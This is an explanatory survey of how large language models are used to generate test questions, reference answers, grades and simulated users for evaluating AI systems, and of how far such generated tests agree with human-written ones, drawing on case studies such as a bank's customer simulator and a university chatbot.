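# Using generative models in place of collected and annotated test data

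## What does a test set supply, and which parts can a generative model replace?

Evaluating an AI system usually means running it on a test set, a collection of inputs with some standard for judging the outputs, and reporting the average result. For a long time, people supplied nearly all of this. Developers collected inputs from real use or wrote them by hand, annotators recorded the correct answers, and experts or crowdworkers graded outputs that a simple rule could not grade. Generative models, especially large language models (LLMs), can now do each of these jobs. The evaluated model is the system under test, and a validator model is a generative model that provides some part of the test. A generated test set is one whose inputs, and often whose answers, come from a validator model.

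*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank tests the chat assistant it runs for customers with card-delivery problems. When a customer writes that a card has not arrived, the assistant looks up the shipment. It may correct the address on file and may issue a new card, but it should not issue a second one days after the first.

An ordinary test of this assistant needs inputs, reference answers and a way to score each conversation. The inputs are the complaints customers really bring, in roughly the same proportions and wording. The reference answers are the ones the test treats as correct, such as whether a customer was entitled to a new card or what the delivery record showed. For scoring, a rule is sometimes enough. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) explains that in τ-Bench, a public benchmark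 of customer-service tasks, an agent passes only if the shop's database ends in the one correct state and the replies contain the requested information. Other scores require judgement, such as whether a reply was concise or whether the assistant passed the customer to a human too early.

### What a test score estimates

Nubank uses the 1,000 conversations per version in its test set to estimate how well the assistant will do across all the conversations it will have. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) write the quantity to be estimated as μ = E[φ(f(X), Y)]. X is an input from the target population, f(X) is the evaluated model's output, Y is the correct answer, and φ is the scoring function, for instance 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. E is the average over the whole population. The test score is the same average over a finite sample.

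The population a test set represents matters even when nobody mentions it. *New Report*, released by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second.

A test score can be wrong because of random error or bias. Random error arises because the score depends on which items happen to be drawn. If an assistant succeeds in a share p of all conversations, the standard error of its score on n randomly drawn ones is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.8, that is 4 percentage points for 100 conversations and 0.4 points for 10,000. Bias is a consistent gap between what the test measures and what its users want to know, and adding items does not reduce it. If an automatic grader inflates a score by ten points, 10,000 automatic grades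 will give a score about ten points too high with a very narrow confidence interval. A score based on 100 human grades would usually be closer to the true value.

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) tested a university chatbot in Warsaw on two sets of questions. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied 322 that they said they had recently needed answered. In one configuration, the chatbot's search component put the right page among its first five results for 89.6% of the generated questions, but for only 52.7% of the 165 student questions that had a right page. Because the generated set was far larger, Kucia and Gawlik also drew 1,000 random subsets of 165 generated questions. No subset scored below 82.4%, so random error cannot explain the gap.

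The student figure is odd because returning the same five popular pages for every question would have scored 54.5%, as high as the best of the three configurations tested.

The collected data that a generative model would replace can itself be biased. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulates a labelling effort that slightly over-samples responses people had rejected, with a correlation of only 0.029 between getting a label and the outcome. The bias persisted as the labelling budget grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. In experiments with seven small open models, *Position* (2025) found that accuracy on a benchmark's original phrasing differed systematically from accuracy over natural rephrasings, in directions that varied by model and task.

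### The four substitutions

When a validator model writes the inputs, the test loses the record of what people ask, how often, and in what words. The Warsaw generator wrote full sentences averaging 15.7 words, while student questions averaged 6.8 and some were just "Timetable?". A quarter of the answerable student questions led to a single page, the academic calendar, while the generated questions were spread over 165 sources. Of the 322 student questions, 157 had no suitable page in the collection because they needed live data or personal details or were too vague, whereas every generated question had a suitable page by construction. Kucia and Gawlik used the tool's default interface, so a more careful prompt might have closed some of these gaps, but writing that prompt requires already knowing what students ask.

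A generative model can supply the reference answers while the inputs remain real. *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys LLMs that produce category labels, worked reasoning, comparisons between responses and written criticism. The test set then lacks observations made independently of any model, such as a carrier's delivery scan, a laboratory result or a specialist's diagnosis. Reference answers from a model contain that model's mistakes, so an evaluated model loses marks for avoiding those mistakes and gains marks for sharing them. The extreme case is circular evaluation, in which the standard of correctness comes from the evaluated model itself or from models with the same errors.

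A validator model that grades or compares outputs is a judge. A test that uses a judge no longer records the reaction of the person the output was for, and the judge's biases affect the score. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most LLM judges favoured whichever of two answers came first, and that they could prefer a longer answer that was no clearer or more accurate. A judge may also favour its own output, an instance of self-bias. Some of these biases can be corrected. On the public benchmarks in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), response length explained 13–17% of the variance between systems, but on items with explicit length and format limits, the correlation between length and score nearly disappeared.

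The most ambitious substitution replaces both the people and their surroundings. At Nubank, a simulator plays the customer turn by turn and makes up the results of the assistant's database lookups. The simulated customer is too wordy. Customers used 50 words or fewer in 89.0% of real conversations but in only 22.4% of simulated ones. Even so, seven in-house experts mistook 15 of 50 simulated conversations for real ones. This substitution loses information about how people behave when a conversation goes badly and how the real software responds. Nubank faked every tool that changes a record, so it did not test for faults in the underlying systems, delays or side effects. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) adds that simulated shoppers also lose information about satisfaction and preference.

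### Measuring how good a substitute is

Suppose an assistant answers 100 customers. Staff read all the replies and pass 70. A judge passes 80, of which staff passed 65 and failed 15. This example illustrates the basic terms below.

- The ground-truth score is the score an output would get from the human, expert or real-world standard that the test should reflect. Its average here is 70%.
- The proxy score is the cheaper score that a validator model gives in its place. Its average is 80%.
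- The agreement rate is the share of items on which the two scores are equal. The 65 shared passes and 15 shared fails make it 80%.
- Judge bias is the average proxy score minus the average ground-truth score for a given evaluated model, here +10 points.
- Rank agreement is how closely two tests order the same systems. Kendall's tau, the usual measure, takes the pairs in the same order, subtracts the pairs in opposite order, and divides by the number of pairs. If two tests of four systems disagree about one pair out of six, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

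A judge can have a high agreement rate and still misrank models, although developers often quote the rate as proof that the judge works. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge with an agreement rate of r can be biased by up to 1 − r in either direction. At 90% agreement, the judge could overstate one model's score by ten points and understate another's by ten, so the ranking is secure only for models more than 20 points apart.

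Dorner and colleagues also construct an example in which an answer key written by a model reverses the ranking of two better models. The questions are yes-or-no, and the key is 80% right. The two better models are right wherever the key is right and on some further questions too, which brings them to 85% and 90%. Each of those further correct answers contradicts the key, so the 85% model scores 95% against it and the 90% model scores 90%. The example is artificial, but when they scored ten leading models of mid-2024 against labels from Llama-3 70B (79% accurate on the exam benchmark MMLU), the order came out badly scrambled.

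### Three uses of a test

How much this matters depends on what the test is for. Someone estimating a level, such as the share of customers who will get the right answer, needs a judge whose bias is close to zero or a way to remove that bias. One way is prediction-powered inference, which corrects many proxy scores with a small human-labelled sample. Someone comparing systems can tolerate more bias, because a bias that is the same for every system doesn't change their order. For someone looking for failures, the average hardly matters, because a bad reply is worth fixing if real customers could trigger it, however rare it is in the test. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore tells evaluators to settle the purpose of a test before anything else.

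Nubank's simulator did better at some of the three than at others. Alcobaça and colleagues compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four deployed versions of the assistant. The same LLM judge graded both sets, so the comparison tests the simulated customers but not the judge.

The simulation estimated the level of failure poorly. The worst version had a failure score of 0.556 in simulation and 0.437 with real customers. The simulation was better at ranking the four versions. It correctly identified the best and the worst but swapped the middle two, giving a tau of 0.67. Six pairs of versions are thin evidence, but a plainer simulator, without the planning and scenario coverage, ranked the best version last. The simulation also caught broken tool calls and a server set-up that lacked the component for reading them.

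Two candidates that passed the simulated screen went to live trials. The first raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 4.90 points over the older assistant, and the second raised it by 8.82 points over the model it replaced. Because the trials included only candidates that had passed, nobody knows how many good ones the screen rejected.

The Warsaw test ranked two search methods incorrectly. On generated questions, a hybrid search that adds keyword matching scored 89.6%, against 84.9% for the plain version on the same database software. On student questions, the hybrid scored 52.7% against 54.5%, a difference of three questions, and took 2.70 seconds per query instead of 1.57. A faculty that trusted the generated test would have chosen a slower chatbot without gaining accuracy. Because every generated question had an answer, the test also couldn't show whether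 the chatbot declines to answer when it should.

Judges in general have difficulty ranking systems of similar quality. *Ask Which, Not How Good* estimates a 45–49% chance that a single judge will put neighbouring systems in a true top ten in the wrong order.

### Why developers substitute anyway

Automatic grading is older than LLMs. BLEU (2002), for machine translation, and the later ROUGE, for summaries, count the overlap between an output and a human-written reference. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), in its review of the field, notes that they are quick and cheap but need that reference and don't measure qualities such as readability and coherence. By 2023, models such as GPT-4 could grade an answer and explain the grade, and the MT-Bench work made LLM judges a standard tool. The International Network now calls automated grading, often by an LLM, "increasingly central" to measuring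 AI capabilities, but asks evaluators to check it against human judgements on a representative sample.

Cost is the most obvious reason to use a generative model. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives rough figures from the literature of $1,000 or more per thousand items for human evaluation and $10–50 for an LLM judge. Specialists cost far more; *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for an oncologist. For the medical benchmark HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 dialogues, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

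Simulation can save time as well as money. Nubank can generate 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes. Its time per version fell from 21.2 days to 4.4 once simulation guided the work, but the 4.4-day figure comes from a successor assistant, so simulation was not the only change.

Privacy is another reason to use generated data, since hospitals and banks often cannot give real records to testers. Tan and colleagues describe the use of GPT-4 to write additional clinical data for the sake of patient privacy. Restricted access to real records also makes a generated substitute harder to check. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), the researchers had to use pseudonymized customer data, which may have affected how realistic the conversations seemed to human raters.

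Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that the top models score near the ceiling and no longer differ by more than statistical noise. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, including 42.9% of those under two years old. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) argues that writing and verifying new tasks takes too long to keep up. A model that can write tasks is therefore attractive, but the evidence that generated tests last longer is weak. The fully generated benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' sample showed little saturation, but they were also recent, and expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated at comparable ages.

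Finally, some tasks produce work that few people can grade. *GDPval* (2025) tests models on professional work products, and its experts needed over an hour for each comparison. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts. The ground-truth score on such tasks therefore depends a good deal on which expert grades the work.

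## How can a generated question come with a correct answer?

A generated question cannot be used for scoring until it has a reference answer, and developers usually generate questions to avoid paying people to write those answers. To get a reference answer without an annotator, a developer can fix the facts before writing the question, compute or prove the answer, write the question from a document that contains the answer, or have the validator model answer its own question and keep the answers it repeats when asked again. These four methods are listed in order of how much they rely on trusting the validator model, from least to most.

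One invented question can go through all four. A flat costs $2,000 a month, and the lease runs from 15 January to 14 July. How much rent is due over the whole term? The answer is $12,000, because the lease lasts six months. A careless reader counts the seven calendar months from January to July and gets $14,000.

### Fixing the facts first

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025) introduces RIKER, a benchmark that tests how well LLMs find information in company documents. Its generator first fills a database with invented landlords, tenants, dates and rents. Templates then turn the records into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations, with variations in tone, section order and optional clauses. No LLM writes any of the text. A query to the same database supplies each reference answer, and a fixed program scores the replies.

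For the lease question, the database holds the rent and the two dates, and the query multiplies the rent by the number of months. If the programmer counted calendar months, the query returns $14,000, and every answer to that type of question has the same mistake. But someone who reads the query carefully can find the mistake and fix all the answers by correcting the query. A template can also have errors. For example, if it leaves the end date out of the informal version of the lease, the documents no longer contain the answer.

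Because the generator has a complete record of its invented world, it can also produce questions about people who don't exist there. The correct answer is that the documents contain no such person. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 95.1% of RIKER's questions about facts that were present, but it invented answers to 17.3% of the questions that had no answer in the documents. GLM-4.5 answered 96.7% of the first kind and invented answers to 2.1% of the second.

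A new random seed gives a new set of documents, which helps if the old set has leaked into training data. Roig ran four models on four sets generated this way. The scores of the two best models varied by 1.5 percentage points each, and those of the weakest by 6.1. The two best models tied at 83.8% on average and swapped ranks between sets, but models separated by larger gaps stayed in the same order. This is good evidence that the choice of seed matters little, but it can't rule out a quirk of the templates, which all four sets share.

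The method works for other material too. *PhantomWiki* (2025) generates random family trees and personal facts, then encyclopedia-style articles about the characters, then questions and answers. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts with a hand-built exam about time series, in which each answer option has its own generator. If the correct option is "random walk", a program generates a random walk. Such an answer can be correct but impossible to identify from the data, because 128 points of a random walk sometimes drift as steadily as a real trend.

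### Running, calculating or proving the answer

When a question has a computable answer, the validator model can write a program to compute it. This removes a common kind of error, in which the question is valid but the model gives the wrong answer. In *Nexus* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, wrote software tests, each with an input and an expected output, and researchers examined the incorrect tests by hand. On six of seven benchmarks, about 80–91% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output rather than a bad input.

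A program for the lease question will multiply correctly, but it may multiply by seven, the wrong number of months. One remedy is to write a second program that works differently, for example by stepping through the lease term and adding $2,000 for each month that begins on the 15th. If the two results differ, the question is discarded.

In *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), an LLM writes a new programming contest problem, a fast solution and a brute-force solution that tries every possibility. The brute-force solution is too slow for a contest but simple enough that it is unlikely to be wrong. Keeping only problems on which the two solutions agreed raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. Errors can remain because the same model writes both solutions and can misread the problem both times.

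AutoCode also writes test suites for existing contest problems, where the contest site's verdicts serve as the ground truth. On 7,538 problems, its suites agreed with 91.1% of the verdicts, compared with 81.0% for the best earlier method. They rejected 14.1% of correct programs and accepted 3.7% of incorrect ones. On 720 recent problems, with a newer model writing the tests and LLMs writing the submissions, agreement was 98.7%.

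AutoCode uses a separate program to reject illegal inputs. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is needed. The expected outputs from the paper's two small Qwen models matched those of accepted programs only 28–59% of the time. A common shortcut is to discard the model's expected output and record what one accepted program returns instead, but this can produce misleading tests when the input is illegal. For example, if the problem specifies a non-empty list and the test supplies an empty one, the accepted program returns something arbitrary, faulty programs return something else, and the test appears to catch bugs.

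With this shortcut, a method of mutating test inputs seemed to catch 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points more faulty programs. When Liang and colleagues removed every test on which other accepted programs crashed or disagreed, the gain fell to between −1.5 and +2.2 points. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the disputed inputs. By a weighted estimate, both judged 94.4% invalid and 3.6% valid. Agreement among programs is therefore a good filter, though the few valid inputs it discards may be the awkward cases a tester wants.

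The answers are worst when they come from the program under test. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, planted faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests from the faulty code. Depending on the library, 8–17% of the tests asserted the faulty behaviour as correct, and only 2.4–4.8% exposed the fault. In one case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test passed only if that error occurred. Test generators normally keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they would have discarded the tests that exposed faults and kept those that accepted them. Real bugs may behave differently from planted ones, but test generators would apply the same rule.

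Proving a program correct is stricter than running it on examples, because a proof covers all permitted inputs. The proof still depends on a specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write specifications and proof steps for 110 small programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The checker accepted 98.2% of the programs, and 96.4% of the specifications were logically equivalent to an expert's.

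In one of the exceptions, a search program was supposed to return any position where a value occurs, but the model's specification required the first. The program happened to return the first position, so the proof succeeded even though the specification was too strict. If that specification were used to check other programs, it would reject a correct one that returned a later position. Faria and colleagues caught such cases with extra tests that ought to fail, such as a claim that the search always returns the first match.

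Human-written checks can also be wrong. SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of coding tasks from real software projects, scored by the projects' own tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentions, and others let incomplete solutions pass. The best models had scored 80.3%, which would require passing at least about a third of the broken tasks. OpenAI's earlier audit, *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, found that at least 59.4% of the problems examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit covered a 27.6% subset of problems that models often failed, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark had this flaw.

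### Writing the question from a source

For many questions, no program could produce the answer, but a document may contain it. The validator model reads a real lease, finds the rent and the dates, and writes a question along with its answer, $12,000. The developer relies on the model to read correctly, which is less demanding than relying on it to know the answer. A person can also check the answer against the passage in a few seconds.

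However, the passage may not contain everything needed to answer the question correctly. If a rider on the last page waives the first month's rent, the correct answer is $10,000, and a model given only the first page will get it wrong. A question can also become ambiguous without its source. "How much rent is due over the whole term?" is clear to someone holding the lease but has no single answer for a system that must search a thousand leases. Researchers have measured how often such faults make model-written reading questions invalid, and the next section gives the figures.

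The correct answer can come from a labelled dataset instead of a text. Some templates in TimeSeriesExamAgent take a heart recording labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, and use that label as the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The answer is then as reliable as the label.

### Letting the model answer its own question

If there is no database, program or document to consult, the developer can ask the validator model the same question many times and keep the most common answer. If the model answers $14,000 in 12 of 15 attempts, $14,000 becomes the reference answer. A stricter rule keeps only questions that get the same answer on every attempt. Both rules catch errors that vary between attempts, but not a misunderstanding that recurs every time.

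Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common such repeated mistakes are. They asked nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters trivia and science questions, and called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. A standard detector that looks for disagreement between samples did about as well as guessing on self-consistent errors, and sometimes worse. These models are small by current standards, and the newest ones surely answer more trivia questions correctly, but voting still doesn't remove the errors that a model makes consistently.

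They are also the errors that an evaluated model from the same family is most likely to share, so wrong reference answers are one cause of self-bias.

### Over-generating and filtering

Generated questions are cheap, so developers usually write far more than they need and discard the doubtful ones. Whether this helps depends on the filter. Suppose a share *a* of the generated answers is right, and the filter keeps a share *s* of the right answers and a share *t* of the wrong ones. After filtering, the share of right answers is

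*as* / (*as* + (1 − *a*)*t*).

If 800 of 1,000 generated questions have right answers, a filter that keeps 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones leaves 720 right and 40 wrong, so 94.7% are right. If the model that wrote the answers does the filtering, and it still keeps 90% of the right answers but approves 70% of its own mistakes, 140 wrong answers remain. Then 83.7% are right, hardly better than the original 80%. Generating ten times as many questions would give a larger test with the same error rate.

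By this arithmetic, AutoCode's improvement from 86% to 94% means a right solution was about two and a half times as likely as a wrong one to pass the check. The check is useful but not overwhelming, even though AutoCode has a brute-force program to compare against.

So all four routes depend on checking an answer being more reliable than producing one. A slow program that tries every possibility meets this condition, and so does a comparison with a passage that states the answer. A model that grades its own answer from memory usually does not, because the check draws on the same knowledge as the answer. A different model may do better. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

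### The safeguards in TimeSeriesExamAgent

TimeSeriesExamAgent turns a dataset of heart recordings, share prices or weather into an exam. An LLM writes question templates as Python functions, each of which picks a series and works out the answer by a rule or from a label. A second LLM then checks each template, but Gwiazda and colleagues deliberately limit it to shallow checks of whether the template is relevant, needs the time series and is unambiguous. The second LLM doesn't judge whether the answer is right, so its own mistakes about heart rhythms or share prices are less likely to get into the exam.

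They also use different model families for different jobs. Claude Sonnet 4 writes the templates, and no Anthropic model is tested. GPT-4o does the checking, but the separation is incomplete because GPT-4o is also a trial student and one of the six models in the final comparison. It finished fifth, so any advantage this gave it was too small to put it near the top.

A shallow check leaves the rule behind the answer unexamined. One published template scores the strength of a share-price trend from the proportion of days that moved in the same direction, the average length of a run and the total return. A share that gained 30% in 100 days, rose on 55% of them and had runs averaging two days scores 0.64. This is below the template's threshold of 0.7, so the reference answer is that the trend "shows signs of weakness". Python calculated the score correctly, but many analysts would disagree with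 that conclusion.

A further filter uses GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as students. Both answer three questions from each template, and the filter discards the template if the weaker model scores higher. This removed 17.8% of templates on the first attempt, while the LLM checker rejected 0.8%. With only three questions, if two equally good students each had an independent 50% chance of answering each one correctly, the one treated as weaker would still score higher 34% of the time. The filter also keeps templates on which every model does badly, because the questions may be hard, but a wrong reference answer would also lower every model's score. The best model in the final comparison, GPT-5, averaged only 51.5%, and it isn't clear how much of the shortfall is due to flaws in the exam. A panel of LLMs rated the questions highly on qualities such as relevance and clarity, but did not rate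 the correctness of the answers.

### Correct answers to unrepresentative questions

Even if every reference answer is correct, people may not ask these questions in practice. About 50% of RIKER's questions concern a single document, 40% combine several and 10% concern things that aren't in the documents. Roig chose those proportions, and a company's employees may have quite different needs. The documents also lack scanning errors, inconsistent formatting and contradictions between sources, so Roig calls success on RIKER necessary but not sufficient for success on real documents. The claim that it is necessary is also an assumption, since the experiments included no real documents.

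The wording of generated questions can also be unrepresentative. Clinicians who reviewed Gwiazda and colleagues' heart questions objected to the phrase "peak-to-peak QRS", which is not how specialists describe the main spike of a heartbeat. Noticing the problem took specialist knowledge, but adding an instruction to use natural terminology fixed it.

Filtering can make a test even less representative. A rule that keeps only questions a model answers the same way every time will tend to remove hard and ambiguous questions, which real users often ask. A generator that starts from a page will also never produce questions that no page answers, which were common among the Warsaw students.

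## Do model-written tests rank systems as human-written tests do?

A generated test with correct answers can still be too easy, or easier for some systems than for others. To check, researchers run the same systems on a human-written test and a generated test of the same skill. They compare average scores to see whether the generated test is easier, and measure rank agreement to see whether the order of the systems changes. Papers report rank agreement as Kendall's tau, Spearman's correlation between the two rankings, or pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs of systems that both tests put in the same order. Without ties, pairwise accuracy equals (tau + 1)/2, so a pairwise accuracy of 0.85 is the same result as a tau of 0.70.

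### How much agreement is impressive?

With only a few systems, high agreement can easily be luck. Four systems can be ranked in 24 orders, so a random order has a 1 in 24 chance of matching perfectly and a 1 in 6 chance of reaching a tau of at least 0.67, the figure for Nubank's simulator.

Adding systems to the comparison helps less if they are very unequal, because almost any test will rank a tiny model below a leading one. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that model rankings on reasoning benchmarks often correlated as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. A model-written reasoning test could therefore agree well with a human-written one while measuring little except general ability.

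Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, had LLMs write questions about two academic papers, one on prosthetic hands and one on test data leaking into training data. The open-ended questions about one paper ranked the evaluated models almost identically to those about the other, with a Spearman correlation of 0.97. The correlation was only 0.61 between rankings from generated and human-written open-ended questions about the same documents.

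A generated test's agreement with a human-written one is better compared with the agreement between existing tests than with zero. *Benchmark^2* (2026) found taus from about 0.62 to 0.99 between pairs of mathematics benchmarks. A generated mathematics test with a tau of 0.7 against a human-written one is therefore about as good a substitute as some other mathematics benchmark, which a developer could download.

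### Rebuilding two reading tests

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, rebuilt two reading tests that crowdworkers had written. CondaQA tests whether a reader understands what a negated statement implies. For a passage about an old college song, one crowdworker asked whether the composer's estate would be earning noticeable royalties today if he had been able and willing to copyright it. DROP requires counting, sorting or arithmetic, such as working out how much more one painting sold for than another. Both tests also include edited versions of their passages or questions, and many of the edits change the answer. A model that answers a whole set of these variants correctly probably understood the text rather than just matching words.

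GPT-4 Turbo wrote the new questions and edits. When it was given the crowdworkers' instructions, at most 25% of its CondaQA questions and 62.5% of its DROP questions were valid, meaning that they met the annotation guidelines. Gill and colleagues then wrote new prompts that guided the model through the task in steps. The model wrote eight questions for each passage, and the researchers kept the first that passed a series of LLM checks. One check rejected CondaQA questions that merely restated the negation, and another rejected DROP questions that needed outside knowledge.

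They tuned these prompts on 16 examples at a time and reached 81% validity for CondaQA and 100% for DROP. On larger samples, validity fell to 72.8% for CondaQA (114 questions) and 88.7% for DROP (115 questions). Each dataset needed its own prompt engineering, since a list of reasoning types greatly improved the DROP questions but more than halved the validity of the CondaQA questions.

Sixteen researchers in natural language processing compared human and generated items without being told which was which. They often preferred the generated ones, though by small margins. For edits that rephrase a negation, they preferred the generated version in 10 comparisons and the human version in 6, with 15 ties. For edits that change what is negated, the generated version won 12 to 11. For DROP edits that add a reasoning step, the human version won 11 to 6. Gill and colleagues think the generated edits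 did well because they were simple and closely followed the guidelines, while crowdworkers interpreted the guidelines in different ways and added flourishes.

To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues kept only valid generated items, paid people to answer them, and removed any on which fewer than two of three agreed. They then tested five models on the human-written and generated versions. The DROP score, F1, measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

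| Evaluated model | CondaQA accuracy, human | CondaQA accuracy, generated | DROP F1, human | DROP F1, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, by an average of 7 points on CondaQA and 21 on DROP. The ranking on DROP stayed the same, but on CondaQA GPT-4o went from last to first and Llama from first to third (tau = −0.2). Llama got the largest share of CondaQA bundles entirely right on the human version (51.2%) and the smallest on the generated version (36.4%), while all three OpenAI models improved. An OpenAI model wrote the items, so self-bias is one possible explanation.

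Chance could account for some of the reordering on CondaQA, because the generated set had only 59 questions and 44 complete bundles, giving each accuracy a standard error of about 5 points. Much of the 21-point gap on DROP may come from the choice of human questions, which were taken from a subset that happened to be unusually hard. When Gill and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,000 questions from the ordinary DROP test set, it scored 83.1, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. They couldn't fully explain why the subset was so hard.

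What survives is that a question's validity, or even an expert's preference for it, is poor evidence of its difficulty.

### Changing the search or changing the language model

Many chatbots, including the one in Warsaw, use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component finds relevant passages and an LLM writes an answer from them. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025), van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx tested whether generated questions can be used to choose between versions of such a system. They used two public question sets based on Wikipedia, SQuAD and ASQA, and two sets of questions that people had asked internal assistants at the software company Pega. Each set had 94 to 100 human questions. GPT-4o wrote 100 more for each set from the same documents, and nobody filtered them.

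One experiment compared four versions of a system that used the same LLM and differed only in their search settings. Three versions passed the LLM at most one, five or ten chunks of text that met a minimum relevance, and the fourth passed it ten with no minimum. When answers were scored with BLEU, which measures word overlap with the reference answers, the rankings from human and generated questions had a mean tau of 0.84. That is about the mean you would get if two comparisons gave identical rankings and two gave rankings that differed by one swapped pair. Two other measures of similarity to the reference answer gave 0.67.

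The agreement is good, but the comparison was fairly easy. Versions that received more text generally did better on both kinds of questions, and a test doesn't need to be very realistic to detect that.

The other experiment kept the search settings fixed and varied the LLM. It compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a 7-billion-parameter Llama, which was missing for one of the Pega sets. This time the agreement was inconsistent. Several combinations of dataset and measure had low or negative taus, so the generated questions sometimes reversed the human ranking.

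Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two causes. One is task mismatch, where the human-written and generated tests set different tasks. ASQA questions are deliberately ambiguous. One asks how many state parks Virginia has, and the answer depends on the year. A generated question from the same collection asked which award a named actor won at a named festival in 2009. A model that is good at clearing up ambiguity gets no credit for it on a test with no ambiguous questions. SQuAD had the opposite mismatch. Its human-written questions can be answered with a few words copied from the text, while the generated ones required an explanation.

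The other suggested cause is style. GPT-4o wrote the reference answers, so a model that phrases things like GPT-4o may score higher for the same content. This would explain why the search experiment went better, since all its versions used the same LLM and wrote in the same style.

Style in the reference answers can't be the whole explanation, because the rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use a reference answer. But GPT-4o-mini scored the systems on those measures, and it may have stylistic preferences of its own. Giving the systems human questions with model-written reference answers would help separate the two causes. Van Elburg and colleagues didn't do this, and with four or five systems per ranking, they didn't test for statistical significance either.

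Even for search settings, the two kinds of test don't always agree well. The Warsaw questions described earlier favoured a slower search method that had no advantage on students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik also found that scores dropped on student questions in six of the seven largest topic categories the two sets shared, so a different mix of topics doesn't explain the drop.

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared search methods at the Danish National Encyclopedia on 1,000 logged user queries and on queries that GPT-5.2 wrote from the articles. In the most expensive method, an LLM writes a hypothetical answer and the system looks for text that resembles it. On real queries, this method returned sources 86.4% of the time, against 72.2% for an ordinary search by keywords and meaning, a gap of 14.2 points. The gap was more than twice as large, at 32.9 points, on a keyword-style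 version of the generated queries.

Both tests rank the slower method first, so their rank agreement on this pair is perfect. But that method took 96 seconds per query instead of 37, and the people running the encyclopedia have to decide whether the improvement is worth the wait. A test that more than doubles the apparent improvement can lead them to the wrong decision even if it ranks the methods correctly.

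### More favourable results

*Zero-shot Benchmarking* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) compared fully automatic tests with human rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 prompts for each task and graded the replies on a six-point scale. A template varied the prompts by topic, difficulty, style, the writer's background and other attributes. For general chat ability, the human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, where people enter their own prompts and vote on the answers.

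In English, the automatic test ordered 198 of the 231 pairs among 22 models the same way as the Arena, a pairwise accuracy of 0.857. Ranking the models by their average score on standard benchmarks gave 0.827. The automatic test's accuracy in Chinese, French and Korean was between 0.83 and 0.85. For translation, it reached 0.79 against a ranking by professional translators, while specialised translation metrics applied to human-written test data reached 0.81 to 0.83.

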